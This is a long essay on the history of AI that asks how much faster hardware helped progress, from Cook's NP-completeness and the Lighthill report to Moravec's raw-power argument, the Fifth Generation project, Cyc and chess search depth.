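Cook studied satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of sentences built from simple statements can all be made true by choosing which statements are true and which are false. It is easy to check a proposed assignment, but with 50 statements there are about $10^{15}$ assignments to try. Cook showed that a computer can quickly translate any problem whose solutions are quick to check into a satisfiability problem. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Karp then showed the same for 21 familiar problems, including several in scheduling and routing, which makes them as hard as satisfiability. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, and a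 quick method for any one of them would give a quick method for all of them.

Nobody has found a quick method or proved that none exists. If none exists, every theorem prover will take impractically long on some problems, whatever rule it uses and however fast its computer. Robinson's logic is even harder because it can describe endless chains like Ann's ancestors, so there is no general limit on how long it might take to find a proof.

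These results concern the worst cases. A family of problems can be NP-complete even if most of its members are easy, and it may contain large groups that are always easy. For instance, if every sentence has the form "if these statements are all true, then so is this one," a program can work out all the consequences in polynomial time. In his 2007 introduction to AI, McCarthy noted that people often solve problems from NP-complete families much faster than the general algorithms guarantee, though they can't do so for every problem. He thought people and programs both succeed by exploiting properties of problems that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had identified precisely.

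NP-completeness means that a program's success on small cases does not guarantee success on large ones. Much of the optimism about hardware rested on the mistaken belief that it did. But NP-completeness can't be used to predict whether a particular program that works on ten blocks will work on a warehouse, and it gives no reason to think that people can do something computers can't.

### Friedberg's random programs

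In the summer of 1957, at IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie, R. M. Friedberg tried to have a computer find its own programs. Theorem provers started from rules known to be sound, but his approach had almost no knowledge built in. The Harvard Crimson reported his reasoning that, to get machines to translate languages or practise a profession, people must either describe these activities exactly or build a machine that can manage without exact instructions.

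Friedberg simulated a simple computer called Herman on an IBM 704, along with a "learner" that varied Herman's program and a "teacher" that checked whether the output was right. He described the method as trying many programs and choosing, for each place in the program, the instruction most often associated with success. He reported "limited success" in 1958, but according to histories of AI, this line of work used thousands of hours of machine time and made almost no progress.

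The premise was correct, since some series of small changes leads from any program to a good one, but finding that series was the problem. On one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of, the machine made several hundred thousand errors before its first successful trial. If a harder task consists of two parts of that difficulty, and the machine gets credit only when both are right, the chances multiply and success takes several hundred thousand times as long. A contemporary estimate was perhaps a million hours of computer time, or more than a century.

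Computer performance doubled about every 18 months for several decades. At that rate, a 300,000-fold speedup takes about 27 years, so in this example each additional part of a task would have required another 27 years of hardware improvement.

If the machine can get credit for each part separately, the times add instead of multiplying, and the two-part task takes only about twice as long as the simple one. In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) ran the machine with and without its scoring of individual instructions and found that scoring could help. They also worked on dividing problems into parts. Successful changes of method like these would have helped more than decades of faster hardware.

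Partial credit is hard to arrange for a computer program, however. Minsky called the general difficulty the "mesa phenomenon". In many hard problems, a small change has either no effect on performance or a large one, so the search moves across a flat plateau with no indication of which direction is better. Machine code is a bad case because changing one instruction in a failing program usually produces another failing program. Later researchers who evolved programs and designs did better, partly because they chose representations in which small changes were more informative.

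### SHRDLU and its blocks

A third way to avoid the explosion was to restrict a program to a small domain. Minsky supervised a series of students who each chose such a domain, and the most famous one was a table with blocks on it, usually simulated. Terry Winograd, also at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that held a typed conversation in English about such a table. His thesis came out as a book in 1972.

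SHRDLU could carry out a command to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it in the box. It had to work out what "one" and "it" referred to, compare the heights of blocks and plan the movements of a simulated hand. It also queried impossible or ambiguous commands and answered questions about both present and earlier states of the table. No earlier program came close to this, including the baseball program that Dreyfus had mocked in 1965.

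The program settled many ambiguities by checking which reading of a sentence fitted the facts about the table. This was feasible with a handful of blocks. A sentence with ten ambiguous places and two possible readings for each has 1,024 combined readings, but in a tiny world most of them can be ruled out immediately because the block they describe does not exist or is in the wrong place. In a larger world, more readings remain possible, and checking each one requires searching through more facts.

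Limiting the program to blocks also hid how much a speaker of English has to know. Winograd's table had neither writing pens nor playpens, so Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen could not cause trouble there. Extending the program to playrooms would have meant writing down the relevant facts about toys, furniture and children. A faster processor would not have supplied these facts, only helped the program search them once someone had written them.

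Several researchers nevertheless took SHRDLU as a sign that AI was back on track. A mathematician in Britain, who was writing a report on the field at the time, added a postscript explaining why he disagreed.

### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. One pressure on it came from the group at Edinburgh, which wanted to buy a DEC10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, for an outsider's opinion. He finished his survey in July 1972, after two months' work, and the council published it the next year with comments by other scientists. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he divided AI research into three categories.

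Lighthill's category A was advanced automation, such as reading print or working out the structure of chemicals. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the two. It covered any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, such as SHRDLU and programs that solve puzzles. He found respectable achievements in A and C, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought B had largely failed, and that AI therefore had little claim to be a single field.

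Lighthill attributed the disappointments to one general cause: the failure to recognise what combinatorial explosion implied for programs with a large store of knowledge. In theorem proving, he wrote, the people most involved now emphasised that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He came close to claiming that faster hardware does not advance AI research, and for provers that combine clauses without guidance, that claim is correct.

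Lighthill then considered the programs that did work. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred a molecule's structure from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments. A simple version generated every possible structure and compared each with the data, which was impractical even for molecules of moderate size. The researchers asked chemists how they worked out structures, and learned that certain patterns of peaks in the spectrum reveal certain groups of atoms. Rules based on these patterns let the program discard most candidates before examining them.

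From cases like this Lighthill concluded that programs succeed only when their programmers put in a lot of human knowledge about the specific problem. He thought the intelligence in such programs was human, and the computer contributed speed and reliability. He applied the same reasoning to SHRDLU, whose programmer he admired. In his view, a large computer and sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a table top, and the combinatorial explosion would "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider subject. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century.

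This argument is weakest where it moves from general methods to general intelligence. Lighthill had good evidence that unguided search fails on large problems and that specific knowledge helps, but it doesn't follow that people have to put in that knowledge by hand, problem by problem. He considered programs that learn but dismissed them on the same ground, saying that learning to recognise spoken words seemed feasible only for a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits.

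The report caused a severe loss of confidence in AI among British academics, including those who decided on grants, for almost ten years. By the usual account, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Work continued on a smaller scale until 1982, when a review meeting led to new funding through the Alvey Programme, a national computing initiative, which called the field "intelligent knowledge-based systems". It is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the argument about combinatorial explosion. The report as published made no detailed recommendations about funding, and some people who remember the period blame political ambitions and personal animosities.

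### Sutherland's and McCarthy's replies

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied to Lighthill in the same volume. He accepted Lighthill's division but said that B should stand for basic research, whose own aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. He argued that automation and brain modelling would both suffer without it.

John McCarthy of Stanford made a similar complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He argued that Lighthill's categories left out the main work of the field, which was to study information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. He also objected that Lighthill treated combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery. AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning, he wrote, and they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. Minsky's 1961 survey supports him, since it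 gives the numbers for checkers and chess on its second page and spends much of its length on ways to reduce search.

Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed partly because they used "heuristic" differently. To Lighthill, a heuristic program stored a large amount of human experience, so he counted each success of heuristics against the hope of general intelligence. McCarthy answered that finding ways to represent knowledge in a computer at all is very difficult, and that most researchers expected to need progress on this before programs could acquire much knowledge by themselves. He saw putting knowledge in by hand as a stage of the research.

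McCarthy's defence of the field's understanding was stronger than his defence of its forecasts. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also described a recurring mistake, citing GPS as one example: somebody invents a general scheme for intelligent behaviour and believes that any problem will fit it once the machine has the specific knowledge. The inventors of two such schemes had published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when, but the schemes proved inadequate. McCarthy's criticism is close to Dreyfus's charge of a first-step fallacy, although McCarthy thought that one of these schemes would probably work eventually.

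McCarthy also criticized researchers for getting a computer to do something no computer had done before and then publishing the fact without explaining which mechanisms made it possible. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. Without such an explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a program will extend to larger problems or has already reached its limit.

### Where more speed would have helped

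A lack of computing power did hold back some of the work that Lighthill described. He listed it among the reasons why researchers had kept to chessboards and table tops, and he found the computer time needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging". If each image takes an hour to analyse, a machine a thousand times faster takes less than four seconds, and the researcher can test an idea on hundreds of images in an afternoon. A faster machine would also have sped up SHRDLU's conversation, but the program would still have been able to talk only about blocks.

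The combinatorial explosion was also a poor guide to which tasks were out of reach. Lighthill said that recognising handwritten characters appeared to be out of reach, and that the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". McCarthy reported in 2007 that by the 1990s speech recognition was good enough for limited practical use, and that United Airlines used it to take flight numbers and city names over the telephone. Researchers had achieved this with statistical models trained on large collections of recorded speech, which changed how the required computation grew with the size of the problem.

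Minsky had described a method of this kind, called hill-climbing, in 1961. The program changes each of its adjustable numbers slightly, sees which changes improve the result, and moves in that direction. Minsky liked that the effort of choosing a direction at each step grows only in proportion to the number of adjustable numbers. A machine 1,000 times faster could therefore handle 1,000 times as many in the same time per step, a far better return than exhaustive search gives. He doubted that hill-climbing would be enough, because a program might stop at a minor peak or never find a slope to climb, and because most interesting combinatorial problems get exponentially harder as they grow. The failures of resolution aren't relevant to those doubts, since a theorem prover has no slope to follow. Friedberg's experiments are relevant, but only for problems in which almost every small change leaves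 the result as bad as before.

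## 1976–1992: the case for raw power and the computers built for AI

Lighthill had blamed AI's disappointments on combinatorial explosion, and Dreyfus had blamed them on the digital computer itself. Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford, offered a simpler explanation in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He estimated that the computers in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the processing power of a human nervous system, and he thought this shortage explained much of the slow progress. He also thought that looking for programs clever enough to run on slow machines was a slow way to achieve machine intelligence.

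He began by noting that octopuses, birds and mammals developed intelligent behaviour separately, which suggested to him that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assume. He cited a film in which an octopus works out how to uncork a submerged fishbowl and takes the lobster inside. The animals closest to people in intelligence all have about a hundred billion neurons, he wrote, while a bee has a million.

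### A million times too slow

The standard computer in AI laboratories was the PDP-10, which the Edinburgh group had wanted to buy. Moravec compared the PDP-10 with human vision by counting simple operations on whole pictures. One subtracts the average brightness around each point from the brightness of the point itself, which makes edges stand out.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a picture of a million points. The part of the brain that processes this picture is about a thousand times as thick as a layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on each picture. At ten pictures a second, this makes 10,000 operations a second. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation. The computer was therefore too slow by a factor of

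$$10{,}000 \times 160 = 1{,}600{,}000.$$

A program may not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture, so Moravec reduced the gap to about 100,000.

He also made a second estimate, based on how many different states a machine can reach and how quickly. If a machine can move to any of $N$ equally likely states in $t$ seconds, its power in bits per second is

$$\frac{\log_2 N}{t}.$$

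By this measure, a machine whose every step is predictable does no computing. In a microsecond, the PDP-10 could carry out one of $2^5$ instructions on one of $2^4$ registers and one of $2^{18}$ memory locations, which comes to 27 million bits per second. Many sequences of instructions have the same result, so Moravec lowered this to about 10 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to start or stop firing a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. The brain then has 1.5 million to 4 million times the computer's power, depending on which PDP-10 figure is used. Moravec put the ratio at about a million.

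The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both assume that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. If large groups of neurons fire together, or if many layers of the visual system repeat similar work, the gap between computers and the brain is smaller. Both estimates also measure the computing power needed to see or think the way the brain does, and a program that used another method might need much less.

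Researchers could use only a fraction of the PDP-10's power. Moravec estimated that sharing the machine reduced the power available to each user by a factor of ten, and that programming in a high-level language reduced it by another factor of ten. Someone running an interpreted program, which the computer translates as it runs, might have 10,000 bits per second, a thousandth of the machine's capacity.

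He expected the gap to close quickly. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought cheap microprocessors would bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. The parts for a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 already cost $1,000. On his forecast, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such computers by 1986, enough to match a person. At the rate he had measured, prices would have fallen only a hundredfold in ten years, and a million dollars would have bought a tenth of the computing power needed.

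### Engines before aerodynamics

Moravec compared AI with attempts at flight before engines were powerful enough. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but it was "heartbreakingly difficult" for inventors whose engines were too weak for their weight, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft. Moravec wrote that with enough power, even a shingle will fly. Engineers learned most about aerodynamics once they had some bad aeroplanes to experiment with, and within a few decades their aircraft had far surpassed birds.

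In the same way, Moravec argued, more processing power would let AI researchers test competing schemes that were still impractical, and the results would often suggest improvements. Faster computers would also run better tools, such as compilers that take over part of the programmer's work and algebra programs that help with theory. He expected speed to lead researchers to new ideas, so his case did not depend on old programs doing better on new machines.

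He also made a much bolder claim, that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only slow machines made them impractical. The comparison with flight depends on this claim. A flat surface pushed through the air at an angle produces lift, so even a shingle can fly with a powerful enough engine. If nobody in AI has found a method that works given enough computing power, faster computers won't solve the problem, just as a stronger engine won't lift a vehicle that has no wings.

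Moravec wrote that many AI researchers had worried in the early days that existing machines might be much too small, but that people had since avoided the subject, partly because it might make AI look impractical and reduce its funding. He also complained of snobbery, saying that many of the most influential people wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and disdained engineering and scale. He wondered what state space travel would be in if the rocket pioneers had looked for the universal laws of rocket construction before building anything.

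### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, whom Moravec had thanked in the essay, wrote a short list of objections the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He saw no guarantee that current ideas in AI could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he added that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

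These opinions are consistent, because it may take a faster machine to find a program that would run on a PDP-10. In his remark about the shortest path, McCarthy gave up most of the hardware claim as it applies to research but kept it for what the finished program would require.

He took Moravec to be arguing that computers should think with networks of neurons because animals do. He rejected this argument because evolution cannot reach every possible design. He allowed that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who in fact used animals mainly to argue that intelligence is not so hard to produce.

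McCarthy called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and used Moravec's numbers to propose a test. The million-fold gap applies to seeing in real time, at ten pictures a second. A researcher who only wants to show that a method works can process one picture slowly. At a thousand operations per picture and 160 seconds per operation, the PDP-10 would finish in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer model, would take 32,000 seconds, so the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable".

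In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec wrote that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the older PDP-10. They cost around $10 million, while a PDP-10 had cost half a million dollars when new.

| Computer | Speed relative to the older PDP-10 | Time for 1,000 operations on one picture |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA model) | 1 | 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours |
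| PDP-10 (KL model) | 5 | 32,000 seconds, about 9 hours |
| Largest scientific computers | 100 | 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes |

The test was a little harder than McCarthy made it sound. Moravec had warned that a million-point picture might not fit in the PDP-10's memory of about 9.4 million bits. At eight bits per point, a single picture would take up most of it. But a programmer could have worked on a smaller picture or on one strip at a time. If anyone had known which thousand operations turn a picture into a description of the scene, a few days of computing would have been enough to show that they worked. Moravec nevertheless repeated the sentence about known brute-force solutions in the 1978 version.

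The test is less damaging to the rest of his case. If a researcher had to try a thousand combinations of operations to find one that works, at nine hours each, the trials would occupy a KL-10 for a full year. A machine a thousand times faster would finish them in nine hours. McCarthy had shown that the brute-force methods were not known, but not that researchers could find them just as soon on slow machines, and his remark about the shortest path suggests he didn't believe they could.

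In 2007 McCarthy still thought that the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough, though his answer on speed no longer mentioned a shortest path. He wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities depended on which mechanisms of intelligence their designers understood well enough to put in. He was also unenthusiastic about computers with many processors, because he thought parallelism had no advantages in itself and made programming awkward. He considered it worthwhile only when someone needed extreme speed. In the 1980s two well-funded groups, one in Japan and one in Massachusetts, had built such computers for AI.

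### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop a new kind of computer within ten years. Kazuhiro Fuchi ran it at a new institute called ICOT, with young engineers on loan from Japanese computer companies. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and the number of engineers at around 100.

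ICOT's *Aim of the Project* names logical inference over a store of knowledge as the central function of future computers. The engineers therefore built their machines and programs around logic. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and rules, such as "if someone is human, so is that person's mother", and the computer answers questions by chaining the rules together. The best-known logic programming language was Prolog, and ICOT developed a relative of it, KL1, for machines with many processors. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, gives the target as 100 million inferences per second.

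Speed of this kind does little to prevent combinatorial explosion. At 150 million inferences a second, the program that combines every possible pair of clauses about Ann's ancestors would complete its fifth round in about 86 seconds and its sixth in about 11,700 years, assuming each new clause takes one inference. Prolog avoids this explosion by working backward from the question, but that is an improvement in method and would help just as much on an ordinary computer.

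The project caused alarm in the United States. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group had built expert programs for chemistry and medicine, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck wrote a book that predicted substantial success and urged Americans to make a similar effort. McCarthy's (1983) *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* gave a more accurate forecast. He considered building parallel machines for logic programming straightforward engineering and had little doubt that it would succeed. He doubted that the project would achieve its larger goal of intelligent processing of knowledge, because common sense required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He wanted the United States to fund researchers' own proposals, because he thought new ideas mattered more in this field than systematic work on old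 ones.

ICOT's engineers reached their speed target. In a later evaluation, Feigenbaum and colleagues reported 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. ICOT built one machine with 512 processors and another with 256, and its theorem prover ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. Speedups are rarely so close to the ideal, which here would be 256 times, because processors usually lose time waiting for one another.

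The theorem prover is also the project's best evidence that speed can matter. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, one of several evaluations by foreign researchers, says that the prover solved open problems in mathematics, which very few theorem provers had done. One of these took three hours on 256 processors and would have taken a month on a single processor of the same power. Stickel called this a qualitative difference, because it made nearly unthinkable tasks doable. After a three-hour search, a researcher can try a different approach the same afternoon, but few people would start a month-long search without good reason to expect an answer.

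Even so, the machines found almost no users outside the project. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that ICOT only demonstrated its applications and never put them to work. The computer manufacturers became disenchanted because the project gave their customers no stream of effective applications and relied entirely on a language outside the mainstream. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, had believed in the approach from the beginning and hoped that ten years would prove it superior beyond doubt, but he concluded that the applications showed it to be practical but not superior. He thought this was partly because ICOT had developed them in an artificial setting, and that the people who needed such programs should have developed them instead.

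Stickel blamed the lack of commercial appeal of ICOT's machines on their specialised processors. A processor designed for one language can outperform an ordinary one at first, but its maker has to recover the development costs from a small market. Makers of ordinary processors sell far more of them and can spend the revenue on improvements, until their products catch up even at tasks that don't suit them. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that ordinary microprocessors had kept getting faster every year, and that most foreign researchers considered the lack of commercially competitive hardware the project's main failure.

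In June 1992, the government offered the software free to anyone. A New York Times report, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close". Fuchi said that people had called him too reckless ten years earlier and now criticised him for failing to achieve such grand goals. ICOT then spent two years moving its software to ordinary Unix computers, as several evaluators had recommended. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* calls the project unfinished and suggests that its fixed long-term plan may have kept its researchers from learning much from outside research.

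Some evaluators were much more positive. Bibel thought that betting exclusively on logic had been "a real bargain", and he was amazed at how much parallel software the engineers had written in about two and a half years. Tick valued the training that ICOT gave a generation of Japanese computer scientists. Neither claimed that the machines had brought AI closer to common sense.

The project tested a narrower question than whether faster hardware helps AI, because ICOT chose one method in advance and built a fast machine for it. Moravec had wanted faster machines so that researchers could compare many methods and drop the bad ones. A machine designed for a single language is poorly suited to that. After ten years, the engineers had much faster machines but still no program with common sense to run on them. The theorem prover shows that the speed was useful when somebody already had a suitable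 program.

### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis conceived the Connection Machine with AI in mind while he was a student at MIT. In The Christian Science Monitor (1990), he explained that a computer might take 15 minutes to recognise an object that an infant recognises in a fraction of a second. Yet neurons compute about a thousand times more slowly than most computers. Hillis thought ordinary computers were slow at this task because most of their circuits only store numbers and take little part in calculation. He wanted most of the silicon to calculate at the same time.

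He founded a company, Thinking Machines, to build the computer. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine*, the first model had up to 65,536 very simple processors that each handled one bit at a time. A network connected them in a pattern based on a twelve-dimensional cube.

Moravec spent part of 1992 at Thinking Machines and tried to run one of his robot programs on a later model, the CM-2. He described the attempt in his replies to Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. The program combined readings from a robot's sensors into a map of the space around it, which required repeatedly lining up two separate grids of data in new ways. The CM-2 he used had 4,096 processors, which communicated slowly unless the data stayed in a regular grid. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of arranging the program and never got more than about 40 MIPS (millions of instructions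 per second) of useful work out of the machine. The Sparc-2 workstation on his desk delivered 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the same job for less money and with ordinary programming.

Several AI laboratories had received CM-2 machines of this size. Moravec said that other users had the same experience and that the machines got very little use. The CM-2 did work well for calculations that fit naturally on a grid, such as finding the stresses in a structure, and Thinking Machines increasingly turned to scientific customers.

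Moravec had seen this difficulty coming in 1976. Much of his essay is about how to connect a very large number of processors so that any of them can send a message to any other. He wanted this flexibility because he could not predict which programs people would write. He adapted a sorting network designed by K. E. Batcher, in which the delay and the cost per processor both grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. Going from a thousand processors to a million would therefore only about quadruple each. The CM-2 had plenty of processors but lacked this flexibility, so its total speed meant little for a program like his.

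Special hardware also risked being outdated by the time it was usable. Moravec recalled that robotics groups had spent decades building cheap special-purpose computers for vision, and that the hardware and compilers always took about five years to work well enough to use. If ordinary computers give ten times as much computing power for the same money every five years, a special machine must start with a tenfold advantage just to match them when it is ready. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer who took part in the same exchange, agreed that special hardware had generally been more trouble than it was worth. But he did not think this had to be true in every case, and gave the chess machine Deep Blue as a counterexample.

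Thinking Machines eventually gave up custom processors too. Its next model, the CM-5, used ordinary Sparc processors and a more flexible network. Moravec thought the CM-5 would have been more useful for AI, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project that he knew of could afford. Instead, he and others ran learning programs on a few dozen idle workstations at a time over the holidays. Thirty Sparc-2s could together run at 600 MIPS, fifteen times the speed he had got from the CM-2, if the program could be split into parts that rarely needed to communicate.

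The Connection Machine therefore provides little evidence about what fast hardware does for AI, because it wasn't fast for programs like Moravec's. Moravec estimated that a PDP-10 in 1976 ran about a million instructions per second. By 1992, he had twenty times that speed on his desk and forty times that speed on a supercomputer, far short of the factor of at least 100,000 he had asked for.

### Knowledge written by hand

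Other researchers were scaling their programs by adding knowledge. To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". DENDRAL had shown that a few such rules could greatly reduce the amount of searching a program had to do. If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, researchers needed more rules, and a faster processor would make little difference.

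MYCIN (1974), one of the first expert systems, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended treatments. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that it did better than medical students and practising doctors, as long as users observed its limitations. It could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, recovery, death or events taking place in time. The specialists knew about all these things, but the knowledge engineers had to force what the specialists told them into a framework chosen beforehand. Doctors using MYCIN had to supply the missing common sense, such as recognising that a patient who had died no longer needed treatment.

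Adding more rules about bacteria would not have removed this limit, because the framework could not represent the missing facts. Like SHRDLU, MYCIN was competent only within its subject, but hospitals have an obvious use for a program limited to infections.

The computer company DEC, which made the PDP-10, had the best-known commercial success. Its computers had many components, and someone had to work out a complete and compatible set for each order. DEC first tried to write a conventional program for this and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system, later called XCON. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and that it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

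XCON also showed how much work it takes to scale a program by hand. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) found that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. A change to one rule can affect what any of the others do, and 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its programmers found it increasingly hard to change, and DEC developed a new rule language to rewrite it. Faster processors could run the rules more quickly but could not help programmers work out which rules to change.

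Douglas Lenat led the largest attempt to build AI from hand-written knowledge. For his doctorate at Stanford, he had written a computer program that searched for new mathematical concepts. It made promising discoveries at first but then made little progress, and a successor had the same problem. Lenat concluded that such programs needed a broad base of common-sense knowledge. In 1984 he started the Cyc project to write that knowledge down, at a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to the Fifth Generation project.

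Lenat (1995) gives examples of the facts written for Cyc: nobody eats while asleep, a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, leave such facts out because every reader already knows them. Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of giving a computer an encyclopedia, and Lenat was trying to write down knowledge even more basic than an encyclopedia's.

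Lenat predicted that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, it would start to learn on its own by reading and running scientific experiments. In 1986 he estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Cyc had about a million assertions by 1994 and about 24.5 million by 2017. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Liu puts the final size at about 30 million assertions, the cost at $200 million and the labour at 2,000 person-years. Liu calls the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

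Cyc's failure is unusually informative because Lenat had said in advance roughly how much work would be enough. The project used about as much labour as the larger of his two estimates and produced more than a hundred times as many statements as his minimum, although rules and assertions are not quite equivalent. A defender can still argue that Cyc needed more knowledge, or better-chosen knowledge. In 2007 McCarthy described its collection of facts as "large but spotty". He also thought that, after more than twenty years, no program yet understood language well enough to learn much by reading, the step on which Lenat's plan depended.

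Cyc found some paying customers. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company representative describes how it detected a possible case of insider trading. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organizational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. The inference depends on the kind of everyday fact that MYCIN lacked. But to set Cyc up for a new customer, the company still interviewed specialists and went through the customer's documents, much as the builders of expert systems had done in the 1970s.

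Cyc's failure is evidence against scaling a program by hand, but not against the goal of giving machines knowledge. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that researchers still have to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, even if nobody ever uses Cyc to do so. Someone can accept this defense of Lenat's goal and still think that 2,000 person-years of writing down facts was a fair test of his method.

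## 1967–2017: chess and Go as tests of speed

Chess is the cleanest test of how much a faster computer helps. Its rules don't change, so a program from 1980 and one from 2020 perform the same task. Players share one rating scale, Elo, on which the gap between two players predicts the score. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64 percent, and one rated 200 points higher about 76 percent. An old program can also be run on a new machine, which separates the effect of speed from that of better programming.

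By 1968, Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, had already beaten Dreyfus. That year, according to *Chess and Informatics*, the chess master David Levy bet John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. A Stanford memorial, *John McCarthy (1927-2011)*, gives a harder condition for the computer, which had to become world champion within ten years. Under either version, McCarthy had to pay. In 1978 Levy beat the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, though he lost one game, the first that any computer had won against a master. A computer beat the world champion nineteen years later.

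### Alpha-beta pruning

McCarthy's students wrote the first program to play chess convincingly, according to the Stanford memorial. The program used McCarthy's alpha-beta pruning method to reduce the number of positions it had to consider. Deep Blue still relied on the method in 1997.

Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each, so there are nine final positions. Higher scores are better for the program. The replies to A lead to scores of 5, 6 and 8. The opponent will choose the 5, so A is worth 5. The first reply to B leads to a 3. The program can drop B without examining the other two replies, because the opponent can hold B to 3 or less and A is already better. If the first reply to C leads to a 4, the program drops C as well. It has examined five positions instead of nine and still picks A, as a full search would.

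The saving depends on the order. If the program had started with B, and the other replies to B scored 7 and 9, it would have examined seven positions. In the ideal case, the program always tries the best move first. A search with $b$ choices at each step, to an even depth of $d$ half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), then examines

$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

positions instead of $b^d$. For chess, with 35 choices, looking six half-moves ahead takes 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Each further half-move multiplies the work by only about $\sqrt{35}$, or 5.9, so a machine 1,000 times faster can search

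$$\frac{\ln 1{,}000}{\ln \sqrt{35}} \approx 3.9$$

half-moves deeper, where the full search gained 1.9.

No program can identify the best move before searching, but simple rules for ordering moves come close. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an estimate that a chess program needs six times the speed to search one level deeper, which is almost exactly the figure for a program that always tries the best move first.

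### What one more half-move is worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of deeper search by having two otherwise identical copies of Belle, his champion chess machine, play each other, with one searching a half-move deeper. He ran 20-game matches at depths from three to eight half-moves. Each extra half-move added 246 rating points on average, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). In a second experiment, Thompson and J. H. Condon had versions searching four to nine half-moves all play one another. The average gain was 217 points per half-move, with a hint of smaller gains from the sixth half-move on.

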